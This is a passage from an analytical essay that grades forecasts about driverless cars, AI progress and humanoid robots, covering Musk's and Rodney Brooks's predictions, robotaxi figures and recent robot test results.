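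In April 2019 Musk said Tesla would have "one million robo-taxis" on the road in 2020. Tesla could hardly have built that many taxis in that time, so the forecast depended on a software update turning customers' existing cars into taxis. According to Brooks, Tesla had no robotaxis at the end of 2020. In July 2020 Musk also predicted Level 5 autonomy, meaning a car that can drive itself on any road in any conditions, by the end of the year, but in December he moved his forecast for full autonomy to 2021.

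Eric Horvitz made a more modest forecast in AI Magazine's betting column. In 2019 he expected a car to cross the United States without human intervention by 2025.

### Two drives across the United States

David Moss, a Tesla owner, left Los Angeles in late December 2025 in a Model 3 running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance software that Tesla sells to the public. The 2,732-mile trip to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, took 2 days and 20 hours. Moss said he had not taken over once, even for parking. Tesla North's *How to Drive 2,700 Miles Across the US* (2026) dates his announcement to December 30.

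Horvitz's forecast came true about a day before its deadline at the end of 2025. If "by 2025" is read as "before 2025 begins", it was a year late. The drive met the condition of no intervention, but Moss had to be ready to take over at any time, so it didn't show that the car could do without a driver.

A Tesla finished Musk's route on January 22, 2026, carrying a team led by Alex Roy, an investor and former motoring journalist, 3,081 miles from the Los Angeles area to New York, partly through snow. Hurd (2026), in *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York*, reports that the car left one team member behind at a rest stop in Pennsylvania, and the others let it make a 90-minute detour to fetch him because they did not want to take the wheel. Roy touched the wheel once by accident, and presumably someone had to plug in the charger, so a strict judge might say that the promise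 is unmet. If those interventions don't count, it was met eight years late.

The car was a 2024 Model S with a newer generation of hardware than the one Musk announced in 2016, so the drive doesn't show that software updates would have been enough for the cars he was selling then.

| Claim | Part | Deadline | Verdict | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: a Tesla will drive from Los Angeles to New York untouched | Capability | End of 2017 | Late | Too early |
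| Musk: a buyer can safely sleep while the car drives | Product | April 2019 | False | Too early |
| Musk: a million Tesla robotaxis | Adoption | End of 2020 | False | Too early |
| Musk: Level 5 autonomy | Capability | End of 2020 | False | Too early |
| Musk: owners will share their driverless cars for money | Adoption | None given | Too vague to score | None recorded |
| Horvitz: a car will cross the United States without intervention | Capability | End of 2025 | True | None |

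### Why handling 99.9 percent of miles is not enough

A driverless car that handles 99.9 percent of its miles without trouble still has a problem every 1,000 miles, or about once a month for someone who drives 13,000 miles a year. American police record roughly six million crashes a year in a little over three trillion miles of driving, or about one every 500,000 miles. If every problem led to a crash, the car would crash 500 times as often as people do. To match them, it would have to handle about 99.9998 percent of its miles without trouble.

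The figure of 500 is not a measured ratio, because most problems would not end in a crash and people also have small collisions that the police never hear about. But with driver assistance, the driver often keeps a problem from becoming a crash. A record compiled with an attentive driver in the car is therefore weak evidence of what would happen without one.

A coast-to-coast drive is a weak test for the same reason. If problems occur at random, on average once every 1,000 miles, a car has about a 6.5 percent chance of covering 2,732 miles without one. With many owners trying, somebody would probably succeed before long, and the successful drives would be the ones that made the news.

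Moss's later record is better evidence. By July 2026 he had reported 20,000 miles without intervening, according to SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved*. A car that needed help every 1,000 miles would almost certainly not get that far, so on his roads the system was well beyond 99.9 percent. But a car that needed help every 6,700 miles would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing so. Ruling out a crash rate worse than the human one with 95 percent confidence would take about 1.5 million miles without a crash, 75 times as far as Moss had gone. His previous streak ended at 12,961 miles, when snow and severe cold in rural Wisconsin made him take over, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *特斯拉车主达成新纪录！FSD连续行驶2万英里全程无接管* (2026).

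Musk understood this argument when he made his forecasts. He told the TED audience that the hard part was making a car work more than 99.9 percent of the time, and that nobody should sleep in a car that crashed one time in a thousand. He wanted a car that was unlikely to crash in a hundred lifetimes, but he still expected to have one in about two years. At 13,000 miles a year for 60 years, a hundred lifetimes of driving come to almost 80 million miles, about 160 times the average distance between police-recorded crashes in the United States.

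He misjudged how long the remaining problems would take to solve. As a system improves, its failures become rarer, so engineers need more driving to find each one and confirm that they have fixed it. Brooks wrote in 2021 that unusual situations had delayed driverless cars, and that some of the trouble came from "pretty common aspects of normal driving".

### Robotaxis in late 2026

People in many American cities can now hail a car with nobody at the wheel. Most of these cars belong to Waymo, Google's sister company. Waymo served three metropolitan areas at the end of 2024, according to Krietzberg, editor of the newsletter The Deep View. In September 2026 it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its total to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Others counted 13 metropolitan areas.

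Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) lists Bloomberg estimates that add up to at least 3,600 cars, a third of them in San Francisco. According to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026), Waymo's cars drove an average of 3.9 million miles a week without a human driver in the second quarter of 2026, and had driven 271 million since 2020.

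*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzed the more detailed figures that California's regulator publishes. Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in the state in September, about 51,000 a day and 50 percent more than a year earlier. Growth since the spring had been slower. Waymo gave 3 percent fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second, apparently in part because it kept its cars off freeways from May until the end of July. Its cars drove nearly half of their miles in the third quarter without a passenger.

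The cars also need people, and Brooks describes three groups of them in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Customer agents talk to riders. Remote staff give instructions to cars that are stuck, and might tell one to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers go out to do jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

In California, the remote team helped a stopped car 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles. By that measure, Waymo's cars drive about 99.5 percent of their miles without help, less than the 99.9 percent in the example above. The service can still work because the cars can usually stop and wait for help before they hit anything. Stopping can also cause problems, and Brooks blames Waymo for an hours-long traffic jam in San Francisco on July 4.

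The regulator recorded 201 Waymo collisions in the quarter, down from 291 the quarter before. The rate was 6 per million miles, which isn't comparable with the police figure for human drivers because the regulator counts any contact, however minor.

Tesla's driverless service is newer and smaller. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the cars in Austin seemed to be running without supervision. The service had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July and more than a million by September 3, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that by November it covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, while Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had drivers. The Cybercab, a two-seat Tesla without a steering wheel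 or pedals, carries passengers in Austin and Dallas, but most of the service uses the Model Y, an ordinary Tesla.

In October Musk wrote that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", after Tesla's cars had driven 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in a week. Lambert points out that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's weekly average in the city for the spring, 406,000 miles. Nationally, Tesla's best week was 558,000 miles, a seventh of Waymo's average. In December Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether this included supervised miles.

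### Whether the service vindicates the forecasts

An optimist can reply that driverless cars did arrive, only later than forecast. Anyone who concluded from the missed deadlines that they would never work was also wrong. Millions of people use driverless taxis, and the service is spreading. In October 2026, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

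Brooks answers that this is not what companies promised, because people still intervene. That test seems too strict for the product claim, since a passenger can ride across San Francisco with nobody driving and only occasional help from remote staff. It is a fair test for Level 5, which no company has reached.

The forecasts were also wrong about how robotaxi services would develop. Musk expected them to use cars that people had bought, running software that would work almost anywhere. Waymo, which has never sold a car to the public, runs its own fleet with laser sensors as well as cameras. It operates on streets it has mapped in detail and opens one area at a time. This approach did not always succeed. Uber handed its self-driving division to another company in 2020, along with $400 million, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024.

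Tesla's service is the best evidence for Musk's version, since much of it uses a model that anyone can buy and the cars rely mainly on cameras. But Tesla also runs it as a fleet in areas it chooses, and people who own the same model must still watch the road. A company can keep its taxis away from roads or weather they can't handle, but people who buy a car expect to use it where they live. Dow (2026) writes in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that Tesla may deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026, but that the buyers would not be able to use them.

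Musk's figure of a million is still far off. If Waymo's estimated fleet of 3,600 doubled every year, it would reach a million in late 2034.

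## Sceptics who reasoned from gadgets that stalled or failed

Most of the forecasters discussed so far saw a gadget doing well and expected too much. Others saw gadgets stop improving or keep making mistakes, and concluded that AI would disappoint too. Rodney Brooks, who kept count of the missed driverless-car deadlines, has left an unusually full record of sceptical forecasts. He directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba. His current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled robots for warehouses and factories, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

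### What the iPod's storage proves

Brooks (2017) describes seven mistakes people make when predicting the future of AI. One is "exponentialism", assuming that whatever has been doubling will keep doubling. His example is the storage of a $400 iPod, which went from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 20, 40, 80 and, in 2007, 160. When he was seeking sponsors for more than 90 research groups at MIT in the 2000s, he impressed them with these figures, then extended the series a few years and asked what people would do with all that memory in their pockets.

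The series follows the rule 10 × 2^(year − 2003), which gives 163,840 gigabytes for 2017. When Brooks wrote, the iPhone with the most storage had 256 gigabytes and cost more than $400, so the rule was too high by a factor of 640. Under the rule, storage should have doubled ten times after 2007, but it had not doubled even once. The best iPod of 2017 held 128 gigabytes, less than the 2007 model.

Brooks's explanation is that customers had enough storage. At roughly 4 megabytes a song, 160 gigabytes holds about 40,000 songs, which would take nearly four months to play nonstop.

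The example shows that a perfectly smooth exponential can stop suddenly without any technical obstacle, but not how often this happens or when to expect it. The same essay also describes an exponential that lasted. Gordon Moore had only four data points when he proposed Moore's law in 1965. He looked ten years ahead, and the trend continued for about fifty, though the doublings became slower. Brooks had five data points for the iPod, and his trend ended immediately. Nobody could have told the two trends apart from the graphs alone. They would have had to ask what people would do with further increases, and for a music player the answer was fairly clear by 2007.

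The stall was also temporary. By 2025 Apple was selling an iPhone with 2,000 gigabytes of storage, about eight times the 2017 maximum, probably because people had filled their phones with photos and video.

Brooks listed three ways for an exponential to fail: it reaches a physical limit, customers stop wanting more, or it was never exponential. Demand for iPod storage had run out, which is the second kind of failure, but he put AI in the third group. The recent jump in AI performance had come from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large sets of examples. He called the jump an isolated event, thirty years in the making, and said that others might follow but that no law determined how often. This was a reasonable warning in 2017, when there was little to measure. Researchers have since found exponential growth in some measures, such as the length of the tasks that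 AI can complete. The iPod is not evidence against that growth, because it illustrates a different kind of failure.

### Forecasts that something will not happen yet

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050, when he would be 95. He used three kinds of date: "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, and "not in my lifetime", meaning after 2050.

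Brooks based few of these on gadgets. He expected a very long wait for a machine that nobody had demonstrated in a laboratory, and a long wait for one that existed only as a prototype. If companies had already deployed something similar at scale, the machine might come fairly soon, if people wanted it. This is closer to an outside view than anything in the earlier cases, although Brooks picked his comparisons by hand. He also reported a case in which the method would have been too optimistic. He would have expected the internet's newer addressing system, defined in 1996, to be universal by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried between 2 and 20 percent of traffic, depending on the type.

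Brooks's dates for physical robots have held. He predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. In a mid-2026 review, he wrote that none had done so yet, and that the homes in promotional videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways. He added that iRobot had put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes, which is some reason to trust him on what homes are like.

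This verdict is disputable. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) refused to count small four-legged robots, on the grounds that they are unsafe around children and can only scramble about. But the 2018 prediction was only about navigation. A grader who applied its wording strictly might count a robot dog that climbs stairs, though scrambling over clutter is not quite the same as finding a way around it.

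Brooks also predicted that no laboratory would show a robot carrying a parcel from a vehicle into a house before 2025, and that nobody would deploy one before 2028. The closest example he mentions is a 2019 film by a carmaker and a robot company, in which a humanoid carries a package from a van, past a scooter lying on the pavement and up three steps. The robot left the package outside, but the prediction required it to be put inside the front door.

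His remaining 2028 date was for a robot that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. He says no robot can yet do even one of them reliably. Neither deployment deadline has arrived, but he has already marked both predictions as correct.

These forecasts were bold in 2018, when companies were promising far more. But a "no earlier than" forecast is correct whether the machine arrives on that date, fifty years later or never, so it is unlikely to be wrong when progress is slow. Someone who knew nothing about robotics could have matched the perfect score so far by writing "no earlier than 2026" beside every robot on the list. Brooks now thinks that useful care robots are "much, much further away" than 2028, so his forecast counts as correct even though, by his own account, it was far too optimistic.

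Such forecasts can still fail. Brooks predicted that investors would not see past the phrase "deep learning" before 2021, but later admitted that many had. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032. Waymo's service in San Francisco already looks very much like that. Brooks leaves the prediction open. Because remote staff help the cars, he puts Waymo in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that appear to have happened but, in his view, not as everyone was promised.

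Brooks has some grounds for complaint. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, his blog post from August 2026, describes a Waymo that would not take him to his house even after he spent 20 minutes on the line with customer support. But his 2018 wording did not rule out remote staff or an occasional bad ride. The category lets him keep a prediction open after most people would have marked it wrong.

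### Deep learning and conversation

Brooks's forecasts about software were riskier, and they did worse. He predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. In his January 2021 scorecard, he judged that this had happened ("So we are there"), citing an article in The Economist about AI's limitations. An article about limitations doesn't quite say that the era is over, so the forecast was at most partly true. It was also a forecast about press coverage, and any journalists who did write off deep learning in 2020 were soon proved wrong.

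Brooks also predicted that AI's "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that papers about it already existed. He now says it was the large language model. The key paper had appeared in June 2017 and the public excitement came in 2023, so the dates fit well. He admits he was "lucky on that date" and had no idea what the big thing would be. As late as January 2023, he thought it might be a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic logic.

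Some readers call this prediction plainly false, because a language model is a deep neural network. Brooks concedes the technical point in his 2026 scorecard, where he describes language models as built on such networks with many more layers. His best defense is a reply he wrote in 2018 to a reader he addressed as Yann, who had objected that deep learning would not disappear, just as heat engines had not disappeared with the steam engine. Brooks answered that he expected only the hype to move on to a new "poster child". He was right by that standard, but the prediction as worded was right about the timing and wrong about the substance.

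The forecast about conversation is the only one in his AI table that he openly based on gadgets. It concerned a program that could remember long-term context and would not fall into obvious patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployment in 2025. He reasoned that deployment would be quick because millions of people already had an Amazon Echo or a Google Home.

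At the start of 2024 he thought half of this had come true, since ChatGPT could talk without falling into recognizable patterns but remembered only the current conversation. In January 2026 he graded himself "too optimistic", because chatbots still lacked anything like a person's memory of events. That seems a little harsh, since ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations since 2025, a crude form of long-term context, even if the model itself does not learn from them.

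Brooks's clearest mistake was about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He agreed with a colleague who had compared it to a ouija board, and wrote that it had "no model of the world". He concluded that its "random rants" would keep it out of any serious product. He had seen real faults in the model, but he assumed they would stay. Within five months, Microsoft announced that GPT-3 would turn plain English into formulas in Power Apps, its software for building business applications. Less than two years after Brooks wrote, OpenAI based ChatGPT on an improved version of the model.

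| Claim by Brooks | Part | Deadline | Verdict | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lab demonstration of a robot that gets around almost any home | Capability | End of 2025 | True, unless robot dogs count | None |
| No lab demonstration of indoor parcel delivery | Capability | End of 2024 | True | None |
| No deployed robot for elder care or indoor parcel delivery | Product | End of 2027 | Not yet due | None so far |
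| No taxi service with free choice of stops | Product | End of 2031 | False, if Waymo counts | Too late |
| The press will declare deep learning over | Opinion | End of 2020 | Partly true | None |
| A successor to deep learning will emerge | Capability | End of 2027 | Partly true | None |
| People will have conversational agents with long-term context | Product | End of 2025 | Partly true | Too early |
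| GPT-3 will not be part of any serious product | Product | None given | False | Too late |

Outsiders have judged the predictions more kindly. In a January 2024 Los Angeles Times column, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, Hiltzik (2024) wrote that they had "held up very well". That is fair for the predictions about robots but generous for those about software. The column opens with Brooks's warning that another AI winter, a collapse in interest and funding, might be "just around the corner". Brooks wrote only that there "may" be one, so the warning can't be scored, but almost three years later it has not come.

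In January 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared, Brooks wrote that progress in his three fields would be "even slower than I thought five years ago", according to Slashdot. This forecast was sensible for robots and spaceflight but very badly timed for language.

### Poor assistants and the smartphone plateau

Anyone who used Siri or a smart speaker in the 2010s had daily evidence that computers were bad at conversation. In a comment on Brooks's 2018 predictions, a reader named Michael said his family had quickly reached the limits of their new Google Home, which could not send an email. Most of those failures came from the assistants' scripted design, and researchers were already working on a different design, but users naturally concluded that AI in general was a long way off.

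Brooks had a similar experience the first time he used ChatGPT, for a programming job on a new Apple computer. It invented convincing names for functions that did not exist. But in his 2026 scorecard he praised the "real progress" of specialized coding assistants over the previous year.

Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a blogger on technology and business, used Brooks's arguments in January 2025 to caution against expecting too much of AI. The post repeats Brooks's list of things we were "not on the verge of", including the end of coding as a job and AI replacing scientists. Nearly two years later, people still work as programmers and scientists, so the list has held. But AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Forecasts about jobs are about adoption, so they can stay true even when the underlying capability changes completely.

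Another common argument compares AI with smartphones. Early smartphones improved enormously every year, but now a new one is hard to tell from the last. On this view, smartphones followed an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, and AI models are reaching the flat part of theirs.

The comparison leaves out why phones seemed to stop improving. Their chips kept getting faster, but owners had fewer ways to notice, because a screen needs to be only as sharp as the eye can see, and a phone that opens messages instantly can't open them noticeably faster. Similarly, once a chatbot handles recipes and short emails well, people who use it for those tasks may not notice when a much better model comes out. They would be right to see a plateau in their own tasks, but it would be little evidence about harder ones.

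A test that starts out too hard for every model avoids this problem. ARC-AGI-3 puts the test-taker into small, game-like environments, gives no instructions, and measures how well it works out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but that figure is not comparable with the standard scores. Mowshowitz also reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup.

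If AI's reasoning had levelled off by early 2026, these scores would have stayed near zero. The rise does not show that every ability improved as fast. Scores can also jump when steady progress brings models to the point where they start solving a test's problems. The scores will soon have to flatten, because no model can score more than 100 percent. Taking that as a sign that AI had stalled would repeat the smartphone argument.

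In January 2026 Brooks wrote that more training "doesn't make things better necessarily", and that the important work was in building controls around language models. The word "necessarily" makes the first claim hard to refute, but the claim was poor guidance for the next eleven months.

### Why the sceptics did better on robots than on language

Brooks bases much of his scepticism on what he calls the confusion of performance with competence. When a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee, we assume they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a person can eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could not answer such questions, and people who credited them with general understanding were badly wrong. Brooks concluded in 2018 that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come".

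Language models broke that rule within about five years. To predict the next word in all kinds of text, a model has to learn something about Frisbees, tax law and programming. A model that can describe the photograph can now usually answer the other questions too. Experience with narrow programs was a good basis for forecasts until researchers began to train broad ones, after which it misled the people who knew narrow programs best.

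No similar change has reached consumer robots. The internet already held vast amounts of text for training language models, but nobody had recorded the forces in billions of human hand movements. Brooks argues that robot companies now collect the wrong data, because they rely largely on video and leave out touch. A four-year-old can open a door with an unfamiliar handle. When Brooks's 18-month-old grandson met a locked door, he ignored the wood and experimented with the lock. A care robot would also have to feel how heavily someone was leaning on it and adjust at once.

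Suction grippers are the main exception, but they support his point. They have become much better at picking packages from a jumbled pile because the soft cup bends to fit whatever it touches and the software has less to control. Like the Roomba, they succeed at a task that avoids the hardest part of handling things.

Mistakes are also more serious in the physical world. When ChatGPT invented those functions, Brooks lost some time. A robot that drops a frail person could kill them. Wladawsky-Berger quotes Brooks's rule that a robot needs at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9 percent of the time, and another ten for each further nine. Brooks thinks real work requires four to six nines, which would mean 20 to 40 years. He offers little evidence for such exact intervals, but his general point is sound. People can use a chatbot long before it is that reliable because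 they can check an answer before acting on it.

Software spreads faster too, because another copy costs almost nothing. Brooks makes this point in his post on time scales, but he also says that software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up. He cites the operating system Linux, which began in 1991 but wasn't adopted by Microsoft until 2012. But more than a billion people were using AI four years after ChatGPT's release. Brooks could reply that businesses take much longer to reorganize their work around a new program than people take to try it, and so far that is probably right.

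This happened quickly because people already had machines at home that could run such a program, as he had pointed out in his 2018 forecast about conversation. He named the Echo and the Google Home, but most people used their phones and computers.

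## Humanoid robots for the home: predictions made since 2021

While Brooks was predicting a long wait for useful home robots, several companies began developing humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people. A machine with legs and hands could in principle use stairs and kitchens built for people, without needing a redesigned refrigerator like the one Androbot had planned for B.O.B.

Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid, later named Optimus, in August 2021. He called the company's cars "semi-sentient robots on wheels" and thought it made sense to put their technology into a human shape, since they already had cameras, batteries, motors and a computer that recognized objects. After ChatGPT appeared, others based their predictions on chatbots. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, said in January 2025 that "the ChatGPT moment for general robotics is just around the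 corner". Supporters also point out that the makers of smartphones and electric cars have made cameras, batteries and motors much cheaper. Gates made a similar argument about sensors and processors in 2007.

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) plotted decades of published forecasts of household and general-purpose robots under the heading "Robotics is always about a decade away". In one of these forecasts, from 1983, a Wall Street analyst told TIME that the real market was ten years off. The researchers still think evidence is mounting that robots are coming.

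### Forecasts due and still open

Musk's first dated forecast came true. In 2021 he expected a prototype humanoid robot the next year, and in September 2022 one walked across a stage. The forecast was fairly easy to meet because he had not said what the prototype would be able to do. In January 2025 he told investors that Tesla would probably build several thousand Optimus robots that year and that they would be doing useful work by the end of the year. A year later he told them that Optimus was still in research and development and Tesla's factories were not using it in any material way.

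The Norwegian-American company 1X makes NEO, a humanoid for the home. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said in March 2025 that 1X would test its robots in a few hundred to a few thousand homes by the end of the year. In October, 1X opened pre-orders instead and promised the first deliveries for 2026. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, still wrote in July 2026 that NEO would reach American homes at the end of the year.

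Brett Adcock, who runs the American company Figure, said in February 2025 that his robots' AI had improved faster than expected. He brought his plans for home robots forward by two years and said that alpha testing in homes would start in 2025. But an alpha test could mean one robot in an employee's home, so the claim is too vague to score.

| Claim | Part | Deadline | Verdict | Direction of error |
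|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: Tesla will have a prototype humanoid | Capability | End of 2022 | True | None |
| Musk: several thousand Optimus robots, doing useful work | Adoption | End of 2025 | False at the deadline | Too early |
| 1X: robots on test in at least a few hundred homes | Adoption | End of 2025 | False at the deadline | Too early |
| Figure: alpha testing in homes will start | Capability | End of 2025 | Too vague to score | None recorded |
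| 1X: the first customers will receive NEO | Product | End of 2026 | Not yet due | None so far |
| Bank of America: 90,000 humanoids shipped in the year | Adoption | End of 2026 | Not yet due | None so far |
| Musk: Tesla will sell humanoids to the public | Product | End of 2027 | Not yet due | None so far |
| Bank of America: 1.2 million humanoids shipped | Adoption | End of 2030 | Not yet due | None so far |

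Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports the bank's forecasts. If both forecasts are for annual shipments, sales would have to grow by about 91 percent a year from 2026 to 2030. Computer sales grew faster than that between 1978 and 1983, so the rate is not absurd, but by 1978 people were already buying computers in large numbers and finding uses for them.

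### Who bought humanoids in 2025

The IFR counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimeters) sold worldwide in 2025 for commercial and professional use. It said most applications were still specialized and often needed teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely.

This was the federation's first count of humanoids. It leaves out robots sold to consumers, Reuters explains, so it can't show how many homes have one. The commercial robots it counted were doing little work. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said many buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for training AI. Carmakers were still only testing humanoids, always fewer than a hundred and sometimes fewer than ten.

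Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, gave a higher estimate of about 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025, but thought that only a few thousand were actually working and that buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) repeats his estimate in an article about Agility Robotics, which has been selling humanoids commercially for longer than any other company. Agility went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion, after reporting $174,362 in revenue and no robot sales for the first half of the year. It also has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots from a single related party, which works out to $300,000 each if the price covers only the robots.

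Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 humanoids for 2026 is nearly 13 times the federation's count for 2025 and 4.5 times Zhou's. The bank may be counting small humanoids and toys that the federation leaves out, in which case its forecast could come true even if few of the robots do any work.

### What a household can buy

NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month, with a $200 deposit. After inflation, $20,000 is less than the Gemini cost in 1985, and NEO has a far better body. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) describes hands that are moved by artificial tendons, can sense touch, and can control how hard they grip, but adds that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

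For now, people make up for much of what the robots cannot do. In October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* ("Humanoids have finally come to apartments, but with one awkward catch", 2026) that NEO is on sale but is controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. Mielnik notes that this raises doubts about owners' privacy. It is unclear how many customers have a robot yet, since another October article still listed NEO as available for pre-order.

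A teleoperated NEO could make the product claim true without making the capability claim true, because the owner would no longer have to load the dishwasher but a person elsewhere would be controlling the robot. Teleoperation could still be a useful step, because each session can record how someone does a chore with the robot's hands. These recordings might include some of the touch data that Brooks found missing.

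Independent tests are scarce. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO before its launch in October 2025, and an operator controlled everything it did. Loading three items into a dishwasher took five minutes. A year later, TIME's *1X Neo* (2026) listed the robot among the year's best inventions. *1X NEO Review* (Mchunu, 2026) relies on the manufacturer's specifications, such as a weight of 30 kilograms and about four hours of running time, which don't show whether the robot can clear a table by itself.

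### Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz

The best recent result on real robots comes from Google DeepMind. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's newest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Google tested it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany.

The robot was Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik. Its job was kitting, which means collecting parts in the order the assembly line will need them. Apollo 2 picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers. One AI model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The system succeeded 96 percent of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

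Apollo 2 had to find each bracket in a bin and work out how to grip it, because the brackets could lie at any angle, unlike the parts that factory robots handled in 1983. It did this on a real production line, which is much better evidence than a company film. But the test covered only one job, with rigid parts that the robot couldn't easily break.

Google did not say how many attempts it counted, how long the test lasted or how fast the line was moving, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. The number of attempts matters a lot. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80 percent, whereas 960 successes out of 1,000 would leave little doubt that the rate was close to 96 percent. It is also unclear whether one attempt means one bracket or a whole set. At 96 percent per bracket, a robot would complete only about two-thirds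 of ten-part sets without a mistake.

Results from Google's laboratory, on tasks more like housework, were lower and much more uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closed a toolbox lid 93 percent of the time, a task the earlier model had always failed. It moved a hanging mug to a table 75 percent of the time, up from 29 percent, and brushed rubbish into a dustpan 52 percent of the time, up from zero. In July, Google's previous model had tied a trash bag in 44 percent of attempts and picked things up from the floor in 46 percent, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. That model also completed a dustpan task 32 percent of the time with a different set of hands, so the rise from zero to 52 percent partly reflects the choice of baseline.

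### Language models in control of a robot

The other result comes from Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which tested general-purpose language models that were not built for robots. The models wrote and ran code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model practiced five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then had to do the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

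GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model also walked the robot to its goal every time. Astra succeeded in only 21 of its 60 attempts at the other six tasks.

The models did worst on the two tasks that most resemble household chores. In 90 attempts to load a dish into a dishwasher, they got a total of five dishes into the rack. None of them finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The test took place in a simulation, where a program calculates every contact between hand and object, so it can't show how well the same code would work with wet plates, worn motors or a child in the way.

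Still, the programs that control robots are improving fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many tests of them. On five tests that the company has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best program completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, and then to 43 percent in three months. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every program designed for robots.

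Playground also reports that relative capabilities rose more than ninefold in those three months, measured by the odds that the leading program beats an older one called π0. Those odds reached about 104 to 1, which means the leading program's win rate against π0 rose from about 92 percent to 99 percent. The company projects that if the recent pace holds, within a year the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots. That forecast extends a three-month trend by twelve months, and Playground itself says that robots are still slow and most real-robot tasks unsolved.

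### Has the missing ingredient arrived?

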